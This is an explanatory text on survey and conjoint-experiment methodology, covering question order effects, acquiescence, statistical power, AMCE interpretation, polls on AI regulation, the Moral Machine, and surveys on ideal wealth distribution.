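Earlier questions can frame later ones. In a 1948 American experiment, a little over a third of respondents would let communist reporters work in the United States when this question came first. Nearly three quarters would allow it when the interviewer had just asked whether American reporters should be allowed to work in the Soviet Union, because the earlier question had brought fairness to mind.

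When people rate several social arrangements, the first may set the standard for the rest. For example, a mediocre utopia looks better after a dreadful one. Researchers usually deal with this by showing the options in a new random order to each respondent. This spreads order effects evenly across the options, so that none benefits from always following the worst, though it doesn't remove the effects. Researchers can also check for order effects by comparing the ratings an option gets when it is shown first with those it gets later. If 600 people rate five options, about 120 will see each option first. Order doesn't always matter. Dafoe and colleagues randomised the order of their questions and detected no relevant effects.

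Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is proposed, inflates apparent support, as bogus answers in opt-in panels do. A split ballot can reveal it if the two versions make opposite claims. Suppose 60% of one random half agree that parents rather than the council should choose schools, and 52% of the other half agree that the council rather than parents should choose. The two figures add up to 112%, although nobody can sincerely hold both views.

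A simple model gives the size of the problem. Let a share $a$ of respondents agree with anything, and let a share $p$ of the others favour parental choice. Then

$$\text{agree}_1 = a + (1-a)p \qquad \text{agree}_2 = a + (1-a)(1-p)$$

The two add up to $1 + a$, so $a$ is 12%. Solving for $p$ gives about 55%, which is still a majority for parental choice but a good deal smaller than 60%. The model assumes that everyone else has a view and reports it honestly, so the result is a rough estimate.

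Researchers can avoid much of the problem by not asking people whether they agree. For example, "Who should choose a child's school, the parents or the council?" contains no statement for a habitual agreer to agree with. A scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable" is also better than "Do you agree that this plan is acceptable?".

People might also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this by repeating five experiments with over 12,000 participants, some of whom they told the purpose of the study. Knowing the purpose did not change the effects. This suggests that differences between versions don't come from people trying to please the researcher, but it is little evidence about acquiescence, since people can agree out of habit without guessing what she hopes to find.

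### How many respondents are enough

In the school example, 200 people read each version. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.2 points, a plausible figure for a five-point scale, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1.2^2}{200} + \frac{1.2^2}{200}} = 0.12$$

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is about 0.24 points. When the wording has no effect, only 5% of experiments will find a significant difference under this rule. The observed gap of 0.4 points is well above this threshold, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.64.

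Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. If the true effect were exactly 0.24 points, about half of all such experiments would fall short by bad luck. To have 80% power, the effect must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.12 \approx 0.34$$

So a survey of 400 respondents can reliably detect an effect of about a third of a point. If the true effect is half that size, the survey will detect it less than a third of the time. When it does, it will overestimate the effect, because only estimates of at least 0.24 points are statistically significant.

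Detecting smaller differences requires larger samples. With the same power, detecting 0.2 points takes about 565 people per version, and detecting 0.1 takes about 2,260. Testing whether wording affects one group more than another also requires a larger sample. If each version goes to 100 parents and 100 other residents, the standard error for comparing the wording's effect on the two groups doubles to 0.24. The researcher could then reliably detect only a difference of about 0.67 points, which is larger than many wording effects. A small survey may therefore find no significant effect of wording even when the effect is large enough to matter.

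### Wording in polls about AI

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults to forecast when an AI system will be able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist by a given date, while others gave the date by which that probability would reach a given level. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference in median forecasts between the two framings.

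The raw answers differ more at the upper end. Members of the public who were given dates and asked for probabilities gave a median of 60% for the year 2100. Those who were given probabilities and asked for dates gave 2075 as the median year by which the event would be 90% likely. The second framing didn't let people answer "never", and the researchers caution that this may have made its forecasts too early. The missing option may have affected the answers more than the framing did.

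This experiment concerned a forecast, whereas polls on whether to pause AI research ask people to judge a policy. The best-known comparison of wordings for these polls was not randomised. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov polled Americans about it with three framings and found 58 to 61% in support and 19 to 23% opposed. In April Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults a similar question and estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

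One of YouGov's framings mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Rethink Priorities referred only to "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed, and it suggests that this more neutral framing may explain the lower support. That is possible, but support was still 60% when YouGov included a short statement of opposition. If presenting only one side had inflated support, adding that statement should have lowered it.

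The two organisations also used different samples, and Dreksler and colleagues warn in their overview of opinion on AI that sampling and timing can affect results as much as framing does. In the same survey, Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. A few months earlier, Monmouth University had asked a very similar question and found 55%. Since nearly the same wording can produce results 15 points apart, a gap of 7 to 10 points between different wordings is very weak evidence that the wording made a difference.

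In the pause polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more under every wording tried, at least in the spring of 2023. Rethink Priorities could have measured the effect of wording by giving each half of its sample a different version. Detecting a difference between 51% and 59% with 80% power takes roughly 600 people per version, before allowing for weighting, and each half would have had about twice that many.

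## Building options from randomised features

A split-ballot experiment tests one change at a time, which is too slow for comparing whole societies. Ten features with two possible values each make 1,024 possible societies, too many to compare one by one. In a conjoint experiment, a computer assembles each option from randomly drawn features. Each respondent judges a handful of these options, and the researcher estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an option's chance of being chosen.

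Marketing researchers have used conjoint experiments since the early 1970s to develop products and forecast demand. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) showed which effects the method can measure and under what assumptions, and many other political scientists have used the method since.

### A society with two features

Suppose a researcher wants to know what people think of two features of a society. One is a basic income, a regular payment to every adult whether or not they work. The other is central control, which here means that the national government runs public services instead of local councils. For each society, the computer tosses a coin to decide whether it has a basic income and another to decide who is in control. It then shows two societies side by side:

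| | Society 1 | Society 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Yes | No |
| Who runs public services | The national government | Local councils |

The respondent picks the society she would rather live in. She may also rate each one, which lets her say that she dislikes both. She then repeats this with new pairs, perhaps five times.

With 1,000 respondents, this produces judgements of 10,000 societies, about half of which have a basic income. If respondents chose 52.5% of the societies with a basic income and 47.5% of those without one, the basic income raised a society's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points.

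The comparison is fair because coin tosses decide each society's features. Societies with a basic income therefore have central control about as often as those without one, and they face the same mix of rivals. In Karnofsky's winning utopia, by contrast, free markets always came with wealth and good friends.

### What the average covers

The 5-point difference is an estimate of the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. To see what it means, take one particular society without a basic income and one particular rival, and find the share of people who would choose the society. Now add a basic income, change nothing else, and find the share again. The AMCE is the average of this change over all the societies and rivals that the computer might have drawn. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it in much the same way. In symbols,

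$$\text{AMCE} = E\big[\,Y_i(1, R, V) - Y_i(0, R, V)\,\big]$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if respondent $i$ chooses the society and 0 if she chooses its rival. The first entry in the brackets is 1 if the society has a basic income and 0 if it doesn't, $R$ is the society's other features, and $V$ is the rival. $E$ is the average over respondents and the random draws of $R$ and $V$.

Averaging makes large designs feasible. In one of their experiments, Hainmueller and colleagues described presidential candidates by eight features, including religion, income, profession and military service. These features can combine into 186,624 different candidates. The 311 respondents saw at most 3,732 of them, far too few to estimate the support for each possible candidate. But about half of the candidates they saw had served in the military, which is enough to estimate the average effect of military service.

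Hainmueller and colleagues' method requires three assumptions. The first is that a respondent who sees the same pair twice would choose the same way both times, whatever she has seen in between. The second is that she would choose the same way if the two options swapped places on the screen. The third is that the computer assigns features at random and every combination under study has some chance of appearing.

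The researcher can guarantee the randomisation and partly test the rest by comparing results from the first pair with those from later pairs, and results from one screen position with those from the other. If earlier pairs affect later answers, she can analyse only each respondent's first pair, though this leaves much less data.

### A positive effect without a majority

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an AMCE of +5 points for a basic income does not necessarily mean that most people would like one, even if every respondent is perfectly rational.

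The two-feature society is enough to show how. Suppose 40% of people care first about having a basic income. The other 60% care first about avoiding central control, and only second about avoiding a basic income. When a society with a basic income meets one without, there are four possible contests, all equally likely:

| Who controls the society with a basic income | Who controls the society without | Votes for the society with | Votes for the society without |
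|---|---|---|---|
| Local councils | Local councils | 40% | 60% |
| National government | National government | 40% | 60% |
| National government | Local councils | 40% | 60% |
| Local councils | National government | 100% | 0% |

The societies with a basic income lose three of the four contests. But they win the other unanimously, because the 60% dislike central control even more than a basic income. Their average share of the vote is therefore 55%.

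The AMCE also includes pairs in which both societies have a basic income or neither does. When two societies are identical, we count half a vote for each. The 40% always choose a society with a basic income over one without, and on average they split evenly when both have one or neither does. So they choose societies with a basic income 75% of the time and those without 25% of the time, a difference of +0.50.

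For the 60%, the basic income matters only when both societies have the same kind of control, which happens in half the pairs. They choose societies with a basic income 37.5% of the time and those without 62.5% of the time, a difference of −0.25. Altogether,

$$0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times (-0.25) = +0.05$$

The AMCE is positive although 60% of people would prefer to be without a basic income.

Abramson and colleagues also provide a way to calculate what share of people might prefer a feature, given its AMCE. In the two-feature case, if each person's view of a basic income doesn't depend on who runs public services, her own AMCE for a basic income is ±0.50 if she puts that feature first and ±0.25 if she puts it second. An average of +0.05 could then come from a population in which anywhere from 40% to 73% want a basic income, so an AMCE this small doesn't show whether a majority wants one.

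Kirk Bansak and the three inventors of the AMCE replied that it is meant to measure how much a feature changes an option's expected share of the vote against a randomly drawn rival, not to count the feature's supporters. In the example, adding a basic income does raise a society's vote share by 5 points on average. They illustrate their point with handedness. Most voters are right-handed and might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate, all else being equal. But hardly anyone would let this decide their vote, so the AMCE would be close to zero, and a campaign manager would be right to ignore handedness.

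Both sides are correct because they answer different questions. Abramson and colleagues ask whether most people would rather have the feature, other things being equal. Bansak and colleagues ask whether the feature wins votes when many other things differ too. Someone putting together a package of policies needs the second answer because it takes account of what people would give up for each feature, though only through the order of their priorities. For example, a person in the 60% might detest the idea of a basic income but detest central control more.

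For research on consensus, the number of people who object matters more. A town deciding whether to introduce a basic income already knows who runs its services, so the unanimous victory over a centrally controlled society would not help the supporters, who would lose by 60 to 40.

Bansak and colleagues think that a conjoint experiment of the usual size can't show what share of people prefer a feature, because each person judges too few pairs, so they recommend asking directly. In a small design, researchers can also look at the pairs that differ in only one feature. Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) propose a more ambitious solution in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*. They assume that people choose according to an underlying score for each option plus random error, and use a neural network to estimate how the scores vary with respondents' characteristics. This could recover the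 spread of preferences across a population, but only if the assumed model of choice is roughly right. *Estimands*, a companion guide to the method, warns that estimating one person's preferences requires more of a design than estimating averages does.

### Strange societies and common ones

Randomising each feature independently will eventually produce an implausible society, such as one with no taxes and free health care for everyone. Respondents may then stop taking the survey seriously, or they may invent an explanation, such as enormous oil reserves, and judge the society they have imagined instead of the one described.

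Hainmueller and colleagues excluded implausible combinations from an experiment on which immigrants the United States should admit. They let an immigrant flee persecution only from countries where this was plausible, such as Iraq or Sudan, and they gave every doctor and research scientist at least two years of college. The data therefore can't show what people think of the excluded combinations. For instance, the effect of being a doctor is an average over immigrants who went to college, and it may not apply to those who didn't.

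Even when every combination is plausible, the AMCE depends on how often each one appears. According to *Why Conjoint Results Depend on Profile Distribution*, a summary of work by de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, most experiments give all combinations equal weight. The effect of this choice can be large. Suppose the computer in our example gives only one society in ten central control, instead of one in two. Two societies now have the same kind of control in 82% of pairs, so the 60% who dislike a basic income vote on it far more often. Their AMCE falls from −0.25 to −0.41, and the overall figure becomes

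$$0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times (-0.41) \approx -0.05$$

The effect has changed sign although nobody has changed her mind.

Hainmueller and colleagues mention that researchers studying elections can copy the mix of features found among real politicians. Imaginary societies have no real mix to copy, so researchers can at best report how often each feature appeared and recalculate the effects for a few other mixes.

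### The Moral Machine

The most famous conjoint experiment is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each scenario had two possible outcomes, for instance hitting three elderly pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the passengers. A computer generated the scenarios at random, varying features such as the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

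In 2018, Awad and colleagues published the results from almost 40 million decisions made in 233 countries and territories. Respondents' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

However, the visitors were self-selected, and those who gave personal details were disproportionately young, male and well educated. Even 40 million decisions from such a sample are weak evidence of what any country's citizens want.

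The forced-choice format also gave visitors no way to answer that a car should ignore the victims' social status. Bigman and Gray (2020) gave people the option of treating both sides equally, and most chose it when the victims differed in personal features such as sex or status. The original format could therefore make people appear to want cars to discriminate when many would have preferred a rule against it. A survey on social arrangements could mislead in the same way if every option favours one group over another.

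*MoCa* (2023) uses AMCEs, as the Moral Machine did, to compare moral and causal judgements by people and by language models. *MoCa* notes that the Moral Machine's random scenarios satisfy the randomisation assumption. Its own stories had to be selected from earlier psychology experiments, and it warns that this may have biased its estimates.

### Seven countries on regulating AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that is closer to the subject of social arrangements and has a much better sample. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 adults how governments or firms should regulate AI. They recruited at least 2,000 people from online panels in each of seven countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set quotas for age, gender and education and weighted the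 answers to correct the remaining imbalances.

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, she read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. The proposals varied in three features:

| Feature | One value | Other value | More popular overall | Gap in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
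| What the rules should strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI | Safety | 12 points |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms | Government | about 3 points |
| Where the rules apply | National level | International level | International | about 3 points |

The two proposals had the same objective in about 43% of pairs, so the objective couldn't affect the choice there. In the remaining pairs, the 12-point gap implies that safety beat innovation by roughly 60% to 40%. The same calculation gives government and international rules only about 53% each.

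Safety was ahead in every country, though in China the lead was too small to be statistically significant. The main text reports India's lead as significant, but the supplement lists it among the results that fall just short. The other two preferences were far from universal. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and government. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans were undecided between national and international ones. A proposal combining all three winning features has the best average, but parts of it have no clear support in several countries.

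The experiment also shows why the assumptions need checking. Respondents chose whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, so position affected choices more than who made the rules or where they applied. This doesn't bias the estimates, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions.

More worryingly, earlier questions affected later answers. The preference for government over firms was 4 points stronger in the second set of pairs than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average gap was about 3 points, respondents must have had very little preference for government when they began. Randomising the order of the topics can't show whether the earlier or the later answers are closer to what people think.

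The preference for safety didn't change significantly with order, and it was slightly stronger among the 61% of respondents who passed a difficult attention check. It held in all three fields and hardly depended on the other two features. The main weakness of this result is the wording, because "people's safety against AI harms" names both a beneficiary and a danger, while "technological innovation in AI" names neither. The introductory texts on risks and benefits may have partly offset this, but "people's prosperity through AI innovation" would be a fairer alternative to safety.

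Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens generally put safety first, but the average effect alone doesn't establish that a majority does. If every respondent had a consistent ranking of the eight possible proposals, a minority of 37% could produce a 12-point effect by caring about safety above all, while the other 63% preferred innovation but used it only to break ties. This is unlikely, because most people would have to care more about who makes the rules and where they apply than about what the rules are for. Lundgren and Tallberg could rule it out with data they already have. About one pair in seven, or some 18,000 pairs, differed only in the objective, and the answers to those pairs would directly measure how many people prefer safety.

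Ratings can show whether people also support the options they didn't choose. On a scale from 1, "strongly oppose", to 7, "strongly support", proposals with the less popular features still averaged above the midpoint of 4. So a respondent who picked safety wasn't necessarily rejecting innovation, and many people may find several kinds of regulation acceptable. But the paper reports averages, which could hide a minority who strongly oppose some of these kinds of regulation.

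### From stated choices to behaviour

People who choose a society in a survey don't have to live in it or pay for it. The most encouraging evidence that their answers are still informative comes from Switzerland, where some towns used to vote by secret ballot on whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked Swiss respondents about hypothetical applicants with the same features and compared the answers with the real votes. The features' effects in the survey closely matched their effects in the votes, and the survey version that showed applicants in pairs matched best.

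The Swiss voters, however, had decided in much the same way as the survey respondents. They read short descriptions of applicants and voted in private. Most political choices are made in less controlled conditions. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) gives theoretical reasons why a feature's effect in a survey can be larger than its effect in real life, or even have the opposite sign, depending on what people pay attention to. For example, a respondent will notice the basic income in a two-row table, but a voter in an election campaign may hear mostly about the tax that pays for it.

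Conjoint experiments are most convincing when the real decision also involves comparing a few known features, as in a referendum on two written proposals. They are a much poorer guide to how people would feel after ten years in a new kind of society, when they would be reacting to many things the experiment left out.

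## Comparing what different groups favour

An average over all respondents can hide disagreement between groups, as it did in the seven-country experiment on regulating AI. Separate results show what each group likes best, but a researcher looking for an arrangement the groups could share also has to find out how each group feels about the others' favourites.

### Rating the other side's favourite

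A cross-rating design compares what different groups favour in two rounds. In the first, each group rates a list of options and the researcher notes the group's favourite. In the second, every group rates all the favourites and a compromise the researcher has written.

Take the town that has to allocate school places. Group L's favourite is a plan in which the council assigns each child a school, and group R's is free choice by parents. In the compromise, parents name three schools and the council picks one of them. The average acceptability ratings, from 1 to 5, might be:

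| Option | Group L | Group R | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| L's favourite (council assigns) | 4.6 | 1.9 | 3.25 |
| R's favourite (parents choose) | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.15 |
| Compromise | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.55 |

The compromise has the best average rating, although it is neither group's first choice and might have received no votes in a forced choice. Each group rates the compromise only one point below its own favourite, but rates the other group's favourite more than two and a half points below.

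The last column treats the groups as equally large. If group L makes up a share $w$ of the sample, the averages over all respondents are

$$\text{L's favourite: } 1.9 + 2.7w \qquad \text{R's favourite: } 4.5 - 2.7w \qquad \text{Compromise: } 3.5 + 0.1w$$

The compromise leads only while L makes up between about 36% and 62% of the sample. In a sample as lopsided as Karnofsky's, the larger group's favourite would win easily. The separate group ratings don't depend on the mix of people recruited, so the researcher should always report them.

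She should also report the spread within each group. With a mean of 3.5, up to half of group R could have rated the compromise 2 or lower, by the same arithmetic used for Karnofsky's utopias.

A few precautions make the design more trustworthy. As with any matched options, the compromise should be as detailed as its rivals. The two rounds should use different people, because the option that comes top of a long list has usually scored well partly by chance, and ratings from the same people would overstate its support. The researcher should define the groups by something other than their answers, such as party or religion. If she sorts people by which plan they like, the groups are bound to disagree. She also shouldn't mention which group favours which plan, because some of group R's dislike of council assignment may really be dislike of group L, unless she wants to test that effect by telling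 a random half of the participants.

### Equal effects and opposite views

In conjoint experiments, researchers often compare groups by calculating the AMCE, the average change a feature makes to an option's support, for each group separately. Two groups can have the same AMCE and still disagree about nearly everything. Imagine that residents accept or reject randomly assembled school plans, half of which include free buses:

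| | Accept plans without buses | Accept plans with buses | Effect of buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group L | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Group R | 20% | 40% | +20 points |

Buses raise acceptance of a plan equally in both groups. But group L accepts most plans even without buses, and group R rejects most plans even with them. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the groups agreed.

*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) recommends reporting marginal means. A marginal mean is the average support for all the options that contain a particular feature. In the bus example, the marginal means are the four percentages in the middle columns. Readers can subtract one from another to get the effect of buses, but they can't recover the level of support from the effect alone.

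Marginal means also solve a problem with baselines. An AMCE compares one value of a feature with another, which the researcher picks as the baseline. When a feature has three or more values, this choice can create or reverse an apparent difference between groups. In this invented example, respondents choose between pairs of plans that differ in who runs the schools, among other things:

| Who runs the schools | How often group L chooses it | How often group R chooses it |
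|---|---|---|
| The council | 60% | 40% |
| Parents' cooperatives | 50% | 50% |
| Private firms | 40% | 60% |

The groups choose cooperatives equally often. But if the baseline is the council, cooperatives have an effect of −10 points in group L and +10 in group R, so group R seems to like them more. If the baseline is private firms, the signs reverse and group L seems to like them more. Leeper and colleagues show that this kind of problem occurs in published articles. They also recommend an omnibus F-test, a single test of whether the groups' preferences differ at all, so that researchers don't have to rely on dozens of separate comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

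Marginal means from a forced choice can't show whether one group finds the options more acceptable than another does, though. Respondents choose one option from each pair, so the average option is chosen half the time in every group, however much the group dislikes the options. If the residents in the bus example had chosen between pairs of plans, and buses had again added 20 points, the marginal means would have been 40% and 60% in both groups. The data would not have shown Group R's hostility to most of the plans. Researchers who want to compare levels of acceptance have to ask respondents directly how acceptable they find the options.

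### Measurement invariance

Even then, a rating of 4 may not mean the same thing in two groups. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same view give the same answers, apart from random variation, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

$$P(Y \mid V, G) = P(Y \mid V)$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $V$ is the person's underlying view and $G$ is her group. If we know her view, learning her group tells us nothing more about how she will answer.

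Groups can violate this condition by using the scale differently. If everyone in group R marks every plan half a point lower than people in group L with the same views, the order of the plans stays the same, but a plan could miss a pass mark of 4 only because of how group R uses the scale. The problem is worse if one group avoids the ends of the scale. If group R holds the views in the first table but records ratings only half as far from the midpoint of 3, its ratings become 2.45 for council assignment, 3.75 for parental choice and 3.25 for the compromise. The overall averages are then about 3.53, 2.78 and 3.43, so council assignment beats the compromise because group R's milder ratings have less influence on the averages.

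Groups can also understand the same wording differently. The phrase "the government assigns" may sound threatening to someone who grew up under a dictatorship but merely administrative to someone else. Translation makes such differences more likely.

Sometimes the researcher's definition of an ideal society favours one group. Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Utopianism and Politics*, discuss an earlier experiment that encouraged people to think about utopia by describing a society with features such as greenness and diversity, which appeal mainly to the left. When conservatives respond coolly, researchers can't tell whether they dislike imagining ideal societies or just dislike that one. Fernando and colleagues instead asked how often people think about an ideal society and whether they like doing so, without specifying its content. In seven datasets from the United States and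 Australia, they found moderate levels of utopian thinking across the political spectrum. In the United States, levels were somewhat higher at both ends than in the centre.

A researcher can check whether groups use a scale differently by having everyone rate the same short description of a familiar arrangement and comparing the groups' scores. This works only if the groups feel the same about that arrangement. Comparisons within a group, such as whether group R prefers the compromise to council assignment, are often safer because they don't require the two groups to use the numbers in the same way.

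### Four visions of an ideal society

Researchers can also derive the options from people's own ideals. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, studied the utopias of ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They report that most people in their samples converged on four visions, which they call Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. Some visions were more common in some countries than in others, but the researchers think they could provide common ground for conversations across cultures.

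A profile is a typical pattern of answers. Researchers usually find profiles by asking people to rate many features of an ideal society, then using a statistical program to group people with similar answers. The number of groups depends partly on which features are listed and on the researcher's rule for when to stop dividing people.

Countries can converge in this sense even if the people within them disagree completely. If a quarter of the people in each country held each vision, the countries would be identical, but no vision would have majority support anywhere. A Futurist would still have neighbours who want a Primitivist society. The finding counts against the idea that the Chinese and the British want entirely different things, but we can't infer from it whether people could live in each other's utopias.

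To cross-rate the visions, a researcher could write a matched description of each one, find people who hold it and have them rate the other three. Some pairs might be easy to combine. A Religious community could run on solar power, for example, and perhaps many people with a Modern Green ideal would be happy to live next to it. In *Greens or Space Invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues have already compared utopias experimentally, prompting participants to think about a Green or a Sci-Fi utopia to study how each affects people's motivation to change society. Motivation matters here because people inspired by incompatible utopias may work against one another. In their later work on politics, Fernando and colleagues warn that campaigners for change may face opposition both from defenders of the status quo and from people who want change in the other direction.

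### Do rich and poor agree about wealth?

The best-known claim of agreement between rival groups concerns the distribution of wealth. In December 2005, Norton and Ariely surveyed 5,522 Americans for *Building a Better America*, using an online panel whose members resembled the population in income and voting. They first showed respondents unlabelled pie charts of the share of wealth owned by each fifth of a nation's people, and asked which nation they would join if chance decided whether they would be rich or poor there. Between a chart of the United States and one based on Sweden, 92% chose the Swedish chart, including 90% of George W. Bush voters, 94% of John Kerry voters, and 89% of those earning over $100,000.

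However, Norton and Ariely based the Swedish chart on Sweden's incomes, not its wealth, because they wanted a distribution clearly between the American one and perfect equality. The vote therefore shows that people of all parties prefer moderate inequality to extreme inequality when they might end up at the bottom.

Next, respondents estimated what percentage of American wealth each fifth of the population owned and said what it should own. Harvard Magazine's *Michael Norton of HBS studies wealth inequality perceptions and preferences* (2011) gives the figures for the two poorest fifths:

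| Fifth of the population | Actual share | Average estimate | Average ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 84% | 59% | 32% |
| Second poorest | 0.2% | 6% | about 15% |
| Poorest | 0.1% | 3% | about 10% |

In Norton and Ariely's survey, women, Kerry voters and poorer people wanted somewhat more equality than others did. But every group wanted less inequality than it thought existed, and none wanted complete equality. Norton and Ariely saw "much more consensus than disagreement".

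Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, suspected that the question was too hard because it asked for each fifth's percentage of total wealth. To answer it from what they know of rich and poor households, respondents have to estimate the average wealth in each fifth, add up the five averages and work out each one's share of the total. They may instead start from an equal split of 20% each and adjust it a little, which is known as anchoring. So Eriksson and Simpson also asked how much wealth, in dollars, the average household in each fifth should have. The fifths contain equal numbers of households, so the ratio between richest and poorest should be the same in both formats, but respondents' ideal ratio was 4 to 1 in percentages and 50 to 1 in dollars.

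They also tried both formats on visits to web pages, which are extremely unequal, and teachers' salaries, which are fairly equal. Answers to the dollar-style question, which asks for averages, reflected this difference, while the percentage question produced low estimates of inequality for both. This is good evidence that percentages are a poor way to measure what people believe about a distribution.

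In a follow-up, Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *The available evidence suggests the percent measure should not be used*, gave 100 people the average wealth of each fifth and asked them to calculate the percentages:

| Fifth | Average household wealth | Correct share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Richest | $1,000,000 | 79.3% |
| Second richest | $200,000 | 15.9% |
| Middle | $50,000 | 4.0% |
| Second poorest | $10,000 | 0.8% |
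| Poorest | $1,000 | 0.08% |

Only nine people managed it. Most of the others said it was impossible or that they didn't know how. Six tried and got it wrong, typically by answering 20% for each fifth.

The same paper compares liberals and conservatives. In percentages, liberals wanted the richest fifth to have 3 times as much as the poorest, and conservatives wanted 5 times as much. In dollars, liberals wanted 50 times as much and conservatives wanted 200 times. The groups seemed to nearly agree when the question used percentages, but their dollar answers differed by a factor of four. The paper doesn't give the number of liberals and conservatives, so the exact factor deserves little confidence.

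It is easy to see how a hard question can manufacture agreement. Let each person's answer be a weighted average of her real view and an anchor that everybody shares:

$$\text{answer} = k \times \text{view} + (1-k) \times \text{anchor}$$

If $k$ is 0.2, a real disagreement of 20 percentage points between two groups shows up in the results as only 4 points. If nobody understands the question and everyone repeats the anchor, the results will show perfect consensus.

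The units matter even for people who can do the arithmetic. If the richest fifth has half of all wealth, a ratio of 50 to 1 leaves the poorest fifth with 1% and a ratio of 200 to 1 leaves it with 0.25%. These shares look almost the same on a chart of percentages, but a poor family would have $20,000 in the first case and $5,000 in the second.

Norton and Ariely (2013), in *American's desire for less wealth inequality*, replied that both formats support their main conclusion. In dollars, people thought the richest fifth had 1,500 times as much as the poorest and wanted it to have 50 times as much. In percentages, they thought it had 20 times as much and wanted 4. Eriksson and Simpson accept that people want less inequality than they think exists, but dispute how much less. On that question, the survey answers are too unstable to support a claim of consensus or give policymakers much guidance,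 because the ideal ratio can change twelvefold with the format. In their original paper, Eriksson and Simpson explained the connection between the two formats to 300 people, of whom 57% said 50 to 1 better reflected their ideal and 43% said 4 to 1.

Groups that agree there should be less inequality may still disagree about how to reduce it, so their agreement does not show that they all support higher taxes. In Eriksson and Simpson's research, most liberals and moderates wanted policy makers to work for a more equal distribution, while conservatives tended to think that the poor should work harder.

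### The same puzzle in forty countries

An international survey found similar agreement about pay. Respondents estimate what a company chairman and an unskilled factory worker earn, then say what each should earn. Researchers divide the chairman's ideal pay by the worker's to get an ideal ratio. *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality* (Pedersen and Mutz, 2019) recounts an earlier analysis of 40 countries, which found average ideal ratios of 3.4 on the far left and 4.0 on the far right. The ideal ratio was 4.7 among people who strongly agreed that income differences were too large and 4.8 among those who strongly disagreed.

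Pedersen and Mutz reanalysed 23,096 of these answers and found that people who think incomes are too unequal also believe the current gap is larger. They would cut it by more, but from a higher starting point. For example, one person might think chairmen earn 20 times as much as workers and another might think they earn 6 times as much, but both might want the ratio to be 5. These people could really agree about the ideal and disagree about the facts. If so, their ideal should stay roughly the same when the question changes.

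The pay ratio people call ideal depends partly on how the question is asked. In an experiment with 577 Americans, Pedersen and Mutz asked some for ideal salaries in dollars and others for the ideal multiple directly. The typical ideal ratio, calculated from their averages, was about 9 to 1 in dollars and 30 to 1 in multiples, probably because gaps look larger when expressed in large numbers. The ideal ratio also rose when the researchers told people the actual one. Pedersen and Mutz treat this as anchoring, though some respondents may sensibly have revised their ideals on learning how large the gap is. Asking people for their ideal before their estimate of the actual ratio made no significant difference, so reordering the questions wouldn't solve the problem.

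The international data also include an example of failed measurement invariance. Only 10% of people who agreed that income differences were too large gave salaries that contradicted their answer, compared with 69% of those who disagreed. Some of these contradictions may only be apparent, since a person can think that chairmen earn a little too much without objecting to income differences in general. But a question that misrepresents one side of a debate far more often than the other will tend to make the two sides look alike.

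Researchers can reduce the problem by giving everyone the same facts before asking for an ideal. In the experiment, respondents' ideal ratios matched their answers to 25 worded questions about inequality most closely when they knew the actual figure.

### Guessing what other people want

People can also be wrong about how many others share their hopes. In 2020 and 2021, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues asked 981 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States what kind of future they wanted after the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the University of Bristol's *People want a better world after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), about 40% favoured a "fairer future with grassroots leadership" and little more than 10% a "return to normal". Yet most respondents expected a return to normal. They thought their own views were in the minority and that most other people wanted to go back to the status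 quo.

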